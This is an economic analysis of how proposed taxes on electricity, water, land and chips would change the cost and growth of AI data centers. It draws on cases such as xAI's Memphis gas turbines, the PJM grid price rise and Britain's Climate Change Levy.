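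For cryptocurrency miners, the rates would be 4.7 cents and 8.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the 4.5 and 8.7 cents that Hebous and Vernon (2023) calculated in an earlier IMF working paper. The IMF set a slightly lower rate for data centers because they tend to be in places with cleaner electricity. The 8.9-cent tax would raise the average miner's electricity price by 85 percent. If electricity made up half of a miner's costs, for example, total costs would rise by more than 40 percent. The two industries would pay broadly similar taxes per kilowatt-hour, but a tax that might put a miner out of business would be a minor expense for the owner of an AI data center.

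### When the chips are already paid for

theCUBE Research calls the 7 percent figure "a trap". Its objection is that the price of the chips hides how much energy matters to a company that already owns them. It cites estimates by David Leitch of ITK Research, an energy analysis firm, that electricity is about 30 percent of a data center's cash running costs when the equipment is moderately busy, and 59 to 85 percent at very large sites that are busy most of the time. In Epoch AI's model, energy makes up about two-thirds of the $0.9 billion that the owner spends on operations each year.

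The $38 billion is by then a sunk cost, which the owner cannot recover by switching the chips off. The 12-cent tax would nearly double operating costs, from $0.9 billion to $1.75 billion a year. A tax that adds 10 percent to the cost of a new data center would therefore seem to be a much heavier burden on an existing one.

But the objection omits revenue, and the owner decides whether to run the chips by comparing revenue with running costs. If the data center earns $12 billion a year, as in the contract described above, the owner would still be more than $10 billion a year better off after tax running the chips than switching them off. Sunk costs make the company less sensitive to the tax once it has bought new chips. It needs enough revenue to cover $9.35 billion a year, including the tax, to justify buying them, but will then keep them running for anything above $1.75 billion a year.

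Old chips are another matter, because the revenue they earn falls as better ones arrive. A gigawatt of old chips that earned $1.5 billion a year would be worth running at a cost of $0.9 billion but not at $1.75 billion. Cottier and colleagues assumed that AI hardware loses about 28 percent of its value each year, based on how fast newer chips improve for their price. If revenue fell at that rate too, we could work out how much sooner the tax would make the chips unprofitable to run:

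ln(1.75 / 0.9) / −ln(0.72) ≈ 2 years

The IMF's 3.2-cent tax would bring the chips' retirement forward by about eight months, and Salinas's tax by about three, regardless of how much the chips earned when they were new.

So the objection is right about chips near the end of their useful lives. An electricity tax that would hardly deter companies from buying new chips could well lead them to switch off old ones. The new chips would have shorter working lives, but they would lose their least profitable years.

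This effect is probably weaker while compute is scarce. Gan reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity. In a shortage, even old chips can earn much more than they cost to run. Long leases probably weaken the effect too, because a company that must pay rent on its chips whether or not it uses them has a good reason to keep using them.

A tax on servers would have the opposite effect on old chips, encouraging companies to keep them longer. The 17 percent server tax and the 12-cent electricity tax add the same amount to the cost of a new data center, but the owner pays the server tax only when buying servers. It therefore makes replacing old chips more expensive without adding to the cost of running them.

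Retiring old chips early may do little to slow frontier AI. Frontier developers prefer the newest chips for training, and old ones are more likely to be used to serve customers or run smaller models. Switching them off also frees space and power, so an owner who has been waiting for a larger grid connection could install new chips and do more computing with the same electricity.

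## Substitution: what companies do when energy, water or land costs more

A tax of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise the cost of Epoch AI's modelled data center by a tenth if the owner kept buying the same amount of power from the grid. But owners can generate their own power, use less of it or use it at different times, and they can avoid expensive water and land in similar ways. These options limit how much a tax can add to the cost of computing, because a company will not pay a tax when avoiding it costs less.

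### Replacing grid power

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has difficulty delivering it to them. Companies that do not want to wait for a grid connection usually generate their own electricity from natural gas on site. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes the machines they can use. Small gas turbines, some of them adapted from jet engines, produce between 5 and 60 megawatts each. Reciprocating engines work like car engines, but an 11-megawatt one can be more than 45 feet long. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, which avoids most air pollution. Combined-cycle plants use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a second turbine with steam, getting more electricity from the same fuel.

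A company can also install solar panels and batteries. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, modelled what this would cost for a 100,000-GPU data center across the continental United States, and compared it with gas and grid power. The waits and prices below come from these two works.

| On-site source | Typical wait | Cost | Main drawback |
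|---|---|---|---|
| Rented mobile turbines or engines | Weeks to months, if any are available | Depends on the lease | Small supply |
| New small gas turbines | 12 to 36 months | $1,500–2,000 per kilowatt | Use more fuel than larger plants |
| Reciprocating engines | 15 to 24 months | $1,700–2,000 per kilowatt | Many small units to maintain |
| Fuel cells | Weeks to install, once delivered | $3,000–4,000 per kilowatt | Core parts last five or six years |
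| Solar with batteries | About 24 months | 21 to 61 cents per kilowatt-hour at two example sites | Large area of land |
| Large combined-cycle gas plant | About four years | Can approach the price of grid power | Slow to build |

The two solar sites, in Colorado and northern California, get almost the same amount of sunlight each year. The Californian site costs nearly three times as much because it has longer spells of fog, and the batteries must power the data center through the worst of them. Both cost figures assume that direct current flows from the panels to the chips without the usual conversions. This design would save 18 percent on average, but some of the safety equipment it needs is not yet on the market.

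Grid power is usually cheaper than on-site gas power for a company that can get it. Newkirk and colleagues use industrial rates of 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Houston and 18.5 cents in southeastern California. They estimate that power from a gas plant of 10 to 20 megawatts in eastern Colorado would cost 25 to 30 cents, and that power from a 320-megawatt plant would cost about 15 cents less. Part of the extra cost pays for spare machines, because an isolated data center can't rely on the grid's thousands of generators when one of its own breaks. In one of Pandey and colleagues' examples, a site that needs 200 megawatts installs 26 engines with a total capacity of 286 megawatts.

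Suppose a large on-site gas plant produces power at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Using it instead of the grid would add about $470 million a year, or 5.6 percent, to the cost of Epoch AI's data center. Solar power at 27 cents, the modelled cost for a site in West Texas, would add 16 percent. If the 12-cent tax applied only to grid power, the owner could switch to gas and avoid almost half the cost increase. The tax would then raise nothing from the site, which would do as much computing as before. Under the IMF's 5.2-cent tax, grid power would cost 13.5 cents, which is less than gas, so the owner would have no reason to switch.

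If a government taxes all the electricity a data center uses, including what it generates itself, the owner can't avoid the tax by switching to on-site generation. The owner then has to pay the tax or use less power.

### Using less power, or using it at other times

Buying more efficient chips is probably the most important way to save power over several years, but a tax adds little to the incentive to do so. If new chips did the same work with 10 percent less electricity, the owner of the modelled data center would save $59 million a year at today's price, enough to justify paying about 1 percent more for servers. Under the 12-cent tax, the owner would save $144 million a year, enough to justify paying about 3 percent more. The shortage of grid connections gives chip designers a stronger reason to save power, because a company with a fixed supply of electricity can do more computing with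 more efficient chips.

Better cooling can save only a limited amount of energy. In Epoch AI's model, eliminating cooling and other overheads entirely would cut the site's consumption by about 12 percent. Software improvements can save more by reducing the number of calculations needed for a given result. But as Ostrovsky points out, companies have so far used such savings to build larger models, and their total energy use has kept rising.

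The grid is short of capacity mainly at peak times. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could free up 76 gigawatts of capacity if data centers partly shut down at those times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, or the equivalent of about 22 hours at full load. However, Ostrovsky notes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. A tax on power used at peak times would encourage it, and would reduce computing by very little.

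### Water and land

Many cooling systems release heat by evaporating water. A closed-loop system recirculates its water and uses fans or chillers to release the heat, while an air-cooled system may need hardly any water. Both generally use more electricity than evaporative cooling. The difference is smaller in cold places, where outside air can provide most of the cooling, than in hot and humid places, which need chillers that use a lot of energy.

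A rough calculation suggests that a water tax could achieve little. In the earlier illustration, the modelled data center spent about $6 million a year on water at $2 per thousand litres. Suppose that cooling without evaporation would take 5 percent more electricity, at a cost of $26 million a year. Ignoring differences in equipment prices, the owner would switch once water cost more than about $8 per thousand litres. Because the owner could switch, even a very high water tax could add at most about $20 million a year, or 0.2 percent, to the data center's costs.

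The switch would relieve the local water supply but increase the demand for power. Companies can avoid this trade-off by using recycled water, which Faivre and Cen suggest a tax might encourage. In Memphis, xAI promised to build a recycled-water plant but paused construction partway through. Finishing it would cost another $100 million, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. The city had no binding agreement requiring xAI to finish. A charge on fresh water would have given the company an incentive to complete the plant, but I see little reason to think it would have reduced the company's computing.

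A company can save land by putting more computing into each rack. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, suggests that liquid cooling could allow racks of 500 kilowatts to 1 megawatt, compared with about 130 kilowatts for one of Nvidia's 2025 racks. The building would not shrink in proportion, because the power and cooling equipment also takes up space. A company can also build on cheaper land, especially for training, which does not have to happen near users. Data centers in orbit would need no land or grid connection, but so far there are only proposals and small demonstrations.

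Some of these substitutes conflict with each other. Patel and Dean estimate that powering a one-gigawatt data center with solar panels and batteries could take 20,000 acres, or perhaps 6,000 if the panels did not turn to follow the sun. A heavy land tax could therefore push a company from solar power towards gas, even though the data center itself needs little land.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

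xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, built its Colossus 1 data center in a vacant factory in Memphis in 2024. The site could at first draw only about 7 megawatts from the grid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's new world's fastest AI data center*, so the company brought in truck-mounted gas generators. These and other mobile machines let it bring a 140-megawatt data center into operation in 122 days.

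xAI rented much of this equipment, so its cost has to be estimated. At the prices in the table, 140 megawatts of new small turbines would cost between $210 million and $280 million, plus spares and fuel. A data center of that size would cost about $5.3 billion to build at Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt. The turbines would therefore add 4 or 5 percent to the initial investment.

Most of the turbines at Colossus 1 were temporary. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview, reports that the number of turbines there peaked at 35 and fell to 12 after the site obtained what appears to be 300 megawatts of grid power. The larger Colossus 2 had no grid power in May 2026. Its electricity comes from turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators in July counted 69 temporary units with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts.

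By then SpaceX was buying turbines as well as renting them. According to Cleanview, SpaceX agreed in April to pay about $2 billion for mobile turbines and related equipment, and had committed another $925 million to turbines through 2029. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the two data centers, so the two commitments together equal less than two and a half months of Anthropic's payments.

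People living nearby face other harms, such as the rise in nitrogen dioxide near Colossus 1. In Southaven, an acoustics firm found that low-frequency noise from the plant could be four to sixteen times as loud as the usual background in a quiet suburb. The portable turbines also waste fuel. Scientific American reports that combined-cycle plants can be about 1.5 times as efficient, so the portable turbines burn up to 50% more gas for the same electricity.

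Mississippi let xAI run portable turbines for up to a year without air permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, arguing that the turbines together amount to a power plant that needs a permit. It estimated that 33 of them could emit 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons. On October 19, a federal judge rejected the Justice Department's attempt to have the case dismissed, without ruling on whether xAI broke the law (Jones 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). xAI's own motion to dismiss also failed (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

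xAI generated its own power because the grid could not supply enough in time, not because of a tax. But the case shows how a company might respond to a heavy tax on grid power, and why such a tax could make pollution worse. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) found that on-site power at AI data centers already produced more greenhouse gas per unit of electricity in 2024 than the grids of almost all the countries involved.

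### What an energy tax did to British factories

Evidence on how businesses respond to energy taxes comes mainly from manufacturing. In 2001 Britain introduced the Climate Change Levy, a tax on businesses' use of electricity, gas and coal that added about 15 percent to a typical energy bill. Factories in some energy-intensive industries could get an 80 percent discount on the levy by agreeing to a target for their energy use or emissions. The targets were easy to meet, and industries beat them by a wide margin from the start.

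Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*, used the discount's eligibility rule to estimate the effect of the tax. Large energy users were more likely to seek the discount, which would have skewed a direct comparison between factories that paid the full rate and those that did not. A factory was eligible only if it emitted pollutants covered by older regulations, and it could not have chosen its emissions with the new tax in mind. Before the tax, eligible and ineligible factories had followed similar trends.

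After the tax began, electricity use fell by about 7 percent in factories ineligible for the discount relative to eligible ones. Many eligible factories never took the discount, so this figure understates the effect of paying the full rate. After adjusting for that, Martin and colleagues estimated that the full tax cut electricity use by 22.6 percent compared with the discounted rate. They found no statistically significant effect on jobs, revenue or productivity, and no evidence that the tax caused factories to close.

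They calculated an elasticity of electricity demand of 1.51, with a lower bound of 0.84 in case they had failed to identify some of the discounted factories. Even the lower figure is a strong response to a modest tax, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the estimated 22.6 percent fall is wide, running from about 1 percent to more than a third. Total energy use fell by an estimated 1.5 percent only, which would fit with factories switching from electricity to other fuels, but that estimate is too imprecise to show whether they did.

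The revenue estimate is also imprecise. By my calculation from the published standard error, it is compatible with anything from a 2 percent fall to a rise of about 20 percent. Losing the discount would have raised total costs by only about 0.35 percent at a factory that spent 3 percent of its budget on energy. Hicks's formula would then predict a fall in output of well under 1 percent at any ordinary elasticity of demand. So the study rules out a large loss of revenue, as the formula would lead us to expect, but it could not have detected a small one.

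Data centers may find it harder than factories to save electricity. A factory might have old motors to replace or machines left running needlessly. A data center uses most of its power for computing and cannot get a 22.6 percent reduction from cooling alone. I therefore expect a much lower elasticity for a data center's total electricity use, at least until it replaces its chips. Its demand for grid power could be much more elastic, because the owner can switch to another source.

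In Hicks's formula, σ is high for grid power and low for electricity as a whole. Taxing grid power or fresh water has little effect on the amount of computing. A tax on grid power mainly changes where the electricity comes from, and a tax on fresh water mainly changes how the data center gets rid of heat.

Companies' ability to substitute helps a government that wants cleaner data centers, provided it taxes the harm itself. For example, a tax of $50 per ton of carbon dioxide would add about $2.65 to the price of a million British thermal units of gas. Based on Newkirk and colleagues' estimate of how fuel prices affect small plants, power from small turbines would then cost about 3 cents more per kilowatt-hour. If the modelled data center ran on such turbines, its total costs would rise by 2.6 percent. The owner could reduce that increase by building a combined-cycle plant or adding solar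 panels, which is what the tax is meant to achieve. But the same flexibility makes the tax less useful for slowing AI, because the company can avoid much of it without giving up any computing.

### When the substitutes run short

Replacing an input usually takes time. Bjørner and Jensen (2002), cited by Martin and colleagues, estimated the elasticity of energy demand in Danish industry at 1.37 when comparing different companies and 0.50 when following the same companies over time. One likely reason is that differences between companies reflect many years of decisions about buildings and machinery, while a single company can change only some of its buildings and machinery from one year to the next. The companies may also differ in other ways, so the higher figure is only a rough measure of the long-run response.

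For AI companies, the delay comes largely from the suppliers of power equipment. Pandey and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the three largest makers of gas turbines were taking orders for 2028 and 2029. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years across turbine models. Transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers, both of which a large on-site power plant may need, often have backlogs of several years.

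xAI avoided the queue by renting, but there are not many turbines to rent. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reports that the company accounted for 1,140 of the 1,700 megawatts on the order book of Solaris, its main supplier. Elon Musk also bought APR Energy, the owner of more than a gigawatt of mobile generators, for an estimated $1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company*. These deals gave xAI power quickly, but they left fewer machines for everyone else. We should therefore be careful about treating 122 days as a measure of how fast the whole industry could replace grid power.

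Patel and Dean are optimistic that suppliers will catch up. They estimate that the big turbine makers expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from 100 gigawatts of turbines. If AI companies paid twice as much, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of the makers' capital spending at current rates. Since power generation is only about 7 percent of a data center's cost, paying double could be worthwhile.

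The turbine makers have been more cautious. They expanded during a boom around 2000 and suffered when orders collapsed. GE Vernova has promised to raise production to 24 gigawatts a year, but Pandey and colleagues say this would only bring it back to the levels of 2007 to 2016. Turbine blades are another obstacle, because four companies make nearly all of the West's supply and also supply jet engine makers.

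Both views can be right about different periods. In the next year or two, higher offers will mostly decide who gets the existing turbines. Over five or ten years, they can pay for new factories. Solar power could help sooner because it takes about two years to build, but Patel and Dean estimate that installing it for a one-gigawatt site could require as many as 30,000 workers.

These shortages matter more for restrictions than for taxes. A company that cannot replace grid power this year can still pay a tax of a few cents per kilowatt-hour, which adds less than 5 percent to the cost of computing. If a government refused all new grid connections, companies without turbines on order might wait years for another source of power. The ban would probably delay them most in its first few years, and would have much less effect on a company that already owned many generators.

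## Demand for AI: whether higher costs reduce what gets built

When a company cannot avoid a tax on an input, its costs rise. In Hicks's formula, the resulting fall in output depends on η, the price elasticity of demand for AI. The worked examples so far used values of 1.1 and 0.3 for η. The higher value is close to an actual estimate, but that estimate is for something narrower than demand for AI as a whole.

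### How users respond to price

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) measured how the use of language models changes with their price. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Sellers there charge by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes.

Better models cost more and attract more users, so comparing prices with use across models would be misleading. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared providers that sell the same model. They could do this only for open-source models, which anyone with enough chips can run and which different providers sell at different prices. They had 32,539 observations, each recording one provider's sales of one model on one day.

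The estimated elasticity is 0.55 without accounting for differences between models, and rises to 1.08 when the comparison is between providers of the same model. The paper's preferred estimate of 1.11 also accounts for lasting differences between providers, such as reliability. Its standard error is 0.22, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5.

This elasticity applies when a single provider raises its price while the others do not. A tax on compute would raise costs for every provider, so users could not avoid it by switching. Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller, but they do not estimate it. OpenRouter's software also chooses the provider for some users, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from an algorithm. Both points suggest that η is below 1.1 in the short run.

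The price elasticity of demand for AI could be higher over several years than in the short run. Firms take time to decide what to use AI for, so a price change that hardly matters this week may affect which products they develop next year. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) assumes an elasticity above 1 because cheaper AI makes new uses worthwhile. Total spending on AI would then rise as its price fell, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) finds falling prices and growing use consistent with this view. But models also improved greatly over the same period, and people were still discovering uses for them, so use would probably have grown substantially even at constant prices.

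Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computing, since a small model needs much less computing per token than a large one. Users who face higher prices could switch to smaller models and generate as much text as before. Many already use less capable models. In December 2025, nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored below about 0.6 on an index of ability, while the best model scored above 0.7. A price increase could therefore reduce computing more than it reduces the number of tokens.

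The estimate leaves out closed models such as Claude and Gemini, which supplied about three-quarters of OpenRouter's tokens by the end of 2025. Their sellers rarely change prices. In a typical week, fewer than 2 percent of closed models' prices changed, compared with 5.5 percent for open-source models. If a tax raised costs slightly, the sellers might accept a lower profit for a while, or wait and charge more for the next model.

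Even the higher value of η implies a modest effect. The 12-cent electricity tax would raise the total costs of a company like Anthropic by about 5 percent. If the company passed the full increase on to its customers, they would use 5.5 percent less AI with an η of 1.1, and 1.5 percent less with an η of 0.3. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, it grows by 5.5 percent in less than three weeks.

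### Spending on the next model

A company decides how much to spend on its next model before that model has any customers. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses a demand curve in which the price per token falls as the company sells more tokens and rises with the model's quality. If the company saves money by training a worse model, customers will therefore pay less for each token, which gives it a reason to keep spending when compute becomes more expensive.

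Competition also gives developers a reason to keep building new models when costs rise. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use on the platform at some point that year. A developer that skipped a generation of models to avoid a tax could lose many of its customers within months.

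It might seem to follow that companies in a race will buy the same amount of compute at almost any price. But in the simplest textbook model of a contest, they don't. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth V, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the compute they buy between them. If one buys x units, the other buys y, and each unit costs c, the first company expects to gain

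Vx / (x + y) − cx

A company buys compute until one more unit would add as much to its cost as to its expected winnings, which happens when Vy / (x + y)² = c. The companies are identical, so x = y, and each buys V / (4c) units, spending a quarter of the prize, V / 4, whatever the price of compute. If the price rises by 10 percent, both companies spend the same amount as before and get 9 percent less compute. Neither falls behind, because their chances of winning depend only on how much compute each has relative to the other.

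If a model must reach a certain size before anyone will want it, both companies instead pay the whole increase and buy as much compute as before, until the cost exceeds what they expect to win and one of them drops out. Real competition probably has elements of both cases, because developers want to beat each other and some abilities may appear only in models above a certain size.

Steady spending on AI during a race therefore does not show that a tax has failed, since the companies may be getting less compute for the same money. The size of the reduction still depends on the taxed input's share of the cost of compute. Representative Salinas's one-cent electricity tax would raise that cost by 0.8 percent, and in the contest above, both companies would buy about 0.8 percent less compute.

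### The value of a data center

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the Carnegie Endowment's financial model of a 100-megawatt data center in the United States. In the model, a large technology company pays for the data center with its own cash and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. The chips rent for $10 an hour at first and are in use 70 percent of the time. The rent falls as newer chips appear, and the company replaces its chips every four years.

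The model values the data center at about $10 billion after subtracting the cost of building it. It adds up twelve years of revenue minus costs, plus a final value for the site equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. It discounts future money by about 6 percent a year after inflation. The results are an average of two cases, one in which the owner waits for a grid connection and one in which it generates power from gas until the connection is ready.

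| Change | Loss of value | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million | 5.4% |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 4.4% |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million | 3.4% |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million | 1.7% |
| Owner can no longer deduct equipment from taxes upfront | $61 million | 0.6% |

The "moderate" tariff is 20 percent on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it. Electricity costs 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in the model, so doubling its price equals a 7.5-cent tax, which is higher than either of the IMF's proposals. All the changes in the table except the delay would together reduce the data center's value by about a tenth, so an owner who believed the model would still build.

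Delay is expensive because a data center of this size earns nearly $200 million a month once it is fully running. Most of that revenue is postponed rather than lost, which is why a year's delay costs far less than a year's revenue. At a discount rate of 6 percent, receiving $10 billion a year late reduces its value by 5.7 percent, or $566 million. This is very close to the model's $543 million, so the result seems to follow almost entirely from the discount rate. (The model discounts by whole years, which makes some results uneven. A six-month delay, for example, costs $353 million, well over half as much as a full year.)

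A one-year delay costs a data center's owner about as much as a permanent electricity tax of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Refused permits and slow grid connections can therefore discourage an investor more than any electricity tax now before Congress.

A delay may reduce the value of a company's chips as well as postpone its revenue. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so a company can often delay buying them if its project is late. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that companies may increasingly commit to fixed delivery dates, and chips could then sit in warehouses while better ones come out. At Epoch AI's rate of $30 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt site needs $3 billion of computer hardware. If that hardware lost 28 percent of its value in a year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, the owner would lose $840 million, more than the model's whole estimate for a one-year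 delay.

The model's estimate of the data center's value depends most on forecast revenue. If revenue is 5 percent higher, the data center is worth 8.5 percent more. Doubling the price of electricity lowers its value about as much as a 2.6 percent fall in revenue. Nobody can forecast twelve years of AI revenue that accurately, so the effect of even a heavy electricity tax would be small compared with the uncertainty investors already accept.

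The forecast may also be too high. The model assumes that the data center's revenue starts at almost $2.4 billion a year and declines as its chips age. The contract for Google's chips described earlier works out to only about $1 billion a year per 100 megawatts, fixed for about five years. If revenue were a quarter lower than the model assumes, the data center would be worth less than $6 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would then reduce its value by almost 8 percent instead of 4.4 percent, but the data center would still be worth building.

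A 100-megawatt data center is also too small to train today's frontier models. The largest cluster that Epoch AI was tracking in March 2026 had a capacity of about one gigawatt. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the analysis is similar at that size because most costs grow in proportion to capacity. This is reasonable for the costs, but they value chips at their rental price, and a frontier developer may value them much more if they help it release the best model first. The cost of a delay to such a company could be well above 5 percent.

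### The price shock on the PJM grid

Electricity users in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest faced a price increase larger than the taxes legislators have proposed. Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) reports that the average wholesale price of power on the PJM grid rose from $77.78 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2025 to $136.53 a year later. The increase is 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, slightly more than the higher of the IMF's two tax rates.

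Much of the increase was brief. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) shows that the cost reached $191 in January, then stayed between $85 and $92 from March to June. It averaged $114.50 over the first half of the year, compared with $76.16 in the first half of 2025. If that increase of 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour lasted, and Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data center paid all of it, the data center's total costs would rise by 3.2 percent.

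Capacity payments to power plants tripled from $6.39 to $19.61 per megawatt-hour. This part of the increase is likely to last longer because auctions have already set high capacity prices for the next few years. Data center planners therefore have more reason to worry about it than about a single month of high prices in January.

Data centers themselves caused some of the shock, up to a quarter of it according to the estimate Ostrovsky cites. Monitoring Analytics calculates that they added $11.11 per megawatt-hour through the capacity market in the first half of 2026. Utility Dive (2026), which reports a similar figure, notes that this excludes any effect on energy prices or transmission costs, so the full effect could be larger.

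Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons*, estimated AI's effect on wholesale electricity prices by comparing places near AI data centers with similar places elsewhere, before and after the release of large models. They found that AI activity raised prices by up to 25 percent in the most affected part of the PJM grid. They rarely knew when or where a company had trained a model, so they relied mainly on release dates, which makes the estimate less certain.

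There is little sign that higher prices stopped companies from building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the largest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP. Total electricity use in PJM was 2.5 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. PJM's capacity auction for 2025/26 allowed for 7,927 megawatts of demand from data centers, and the latest auction, for 2028/29, allowed for 21,470 megawatts. The latest auction reached its price cap while the shortfall in reserves grew (Howland 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

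These figures fit the theory but do not test it well. The national figure covers construction everywhere, so construction could have fallen in PJM even if the national total did not. The auction figures are forecasts, and PJM's critics doubt them. In November, the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). Many planned data centers may never be built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that two-thirds of data centers' requests for power disappear when developers have to pay to make them. A fee that eliminates these speculative requests can look effective without preventing any construction.

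The more serious problem is that demand for AI raised both the price of power and the number of data centers, so the fact that they rose together does not show that higher prices have no effect on construction. Isolating the effect of price requires an increase unrelated to AI. The January spike comes closest, because prices fell within two months while the data centers kept running, but two months is too short to change many construction plans.

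Texas is a possible comparison to PJM because it has also seen strong demand from data centers, but Ostrovsky reports that its electricity prices rose much less. If price mattered a great deal, companies should have moved projects from PJM to Texas. Even such a move would be hard to attribute to price, because Texas also connects new projects to its grid faster.

The monitor proposes that data centers buy their capacity in a separate auction so that other customers do not pay for it, which would raise data centers' costs further. It estimates that data centers added $6.3 billion to capacity charges for 2028/29, or about $293,000 per megawatt per year when spread over 21,470 megawatts. At that rate, Epoch AI's data center, with its peak demand of 1,140 megawatts, would pay about $335 million a year, raising its total cost by about 4 percent. A charge of this size would protect households and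 probably leave most projects worth building.

### When money is short

A company may still be unable to pay a tax on a project that is worth more than it costs, because frontier developers spend heavily before their revenue arrives and need lenders or investors to cover the difference. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that most of the largest American technology companies were paying for data centers mainly out of profits in mid-2026, while Oracle and some others relied mostly on debt. OpenAI and Anthropic often rent compute that richer partners have secured for them.

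Suppose a developer has raised $10 billion to rent compute and cannot raise more. If the 12-cent electricity tax increases the rent by 7 percent, the developer gets 6.5 percent less compute, even if its customers would have paid the difference. The elasticity of their demand doesn't change this, because the developer's cash limits how much it can rent.

A tax can also be small compared with revenue but large compared with profit. For example, an operator might build Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data center with borrowed money and rent it out for a fixed $9 billion a year. If its costs, including interest, were $8.5 billion a year, its profit would be $500 million. The IMF's higher tax would cost it $369 million, which is 4 percent of its revenue but nearly three-quarters of its profit. If lenders knew about the tax in advance, they might refuse to finance the project unless the tenant agreed to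 pay more.

Investors can raise the cost of computing far more than most input taxes would if they require a higher return. In Epoch AI's model, servers last five years and investors require a return of 6.4 percent. If they required 10 percent, the servers would cost an extra $500 million a year, about as much as an electricity tax of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour would add. A tax that made investors nervous could therefore raise costs more by increasing the return they require than through the tax payments.

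Delays are especially hard on borrowers. By Epoch AI's higher estimate, a one-gigawatt data center costs $14 billion before any computer hardware. If a company had already borrowed and spent all of that at 8 percent interest, a one-year delay in its grid connection would cost $1.1 billion in interest, with no revenue to pay it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that such delays can force companies to renegotiate their financing or can make a deal collapse. They leave this risk out of their own model because they assume the owner pays in cash.

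This is a good reason to think small taxes sometimes matter, but it does not make their usual effect large. A developer with a fixed budget would buy only about 0.8 percent less compute under Salinas's tax. The tax would have a much bigger effect only if it stopped investors from financing projects they would otherwise fund. Few projects are likely to be that close to losing their financing while investors expect revenue to grow quickly. If those expectations fell, many more would be. The tax would then slow construction most when construction was already slowing, and could lead developers to cancel data centers even if it had made little difference during the boom.

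Companies that depend on borrowing would probably cancel projects first. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have profits from other businesses and could take over some of the sites, power contracts and chips that weaker companies gave up. The global drop in computing would then depend on whether chipmakers cut production or found other buyers.

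## Chips: who pays a tax when supply is short

When chip factories are already running at full capacity, sellers may end up paying most of a tax on chips, and the number of chips sold may hardly change. If buyers paid the whole tax, it should slow AI more than a tax on any other input, going by cost share. Servers make up 60 percent of the cost of Epoch AI's modelled data center, so a 10 percent tax on them would then add 6 percent to the cost of computing, compared with 0.7 percent for a 10 percent tax on electricity.

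### A fixed number of chips

Suppose competing chipmakers can produce exactly 100 chips this quarter, and $30,000 is the highest price at which customers will buy them all. The government then taxes buyers $3,000 per chip. If sellers keep their price at $30,000, each chip costs buyers $33,000 with the tax, and some chips go unsold. Sellers would rather cut the price than keep the chips, so the price falls to $27,000, at which all 100 sell again. Buyers still pay $30,000 per chip, including the tax, and the $300,000 the government collects comes entirely out of the sellers' earnings.

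Tax incidence is the economists' term for who ends up poorer because of a tax, whoever formally pays it. Let e be the elasticity of supply of chips and d the elasticity of demand for them. A tax of t percent raises the price buyers pay by b percent and lowers the price sellers receive by t − b percent. Buyers then want db percent fewer chips, and sellers offer e(t − b) percent fewer. These two reductions must be equal, which gives

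b = t × e / (e + d)

Buyers pay none of the tax if the supply elasticity e is zero, as in the example, and all of it if sellers can produce any quantity at the same price. In the earlier illustrative case with a cost share of 0.6, the elasticity of demand for the input was 0.7. With that value and an e of 1, buyers would pay 59 percent of a tax on chips.

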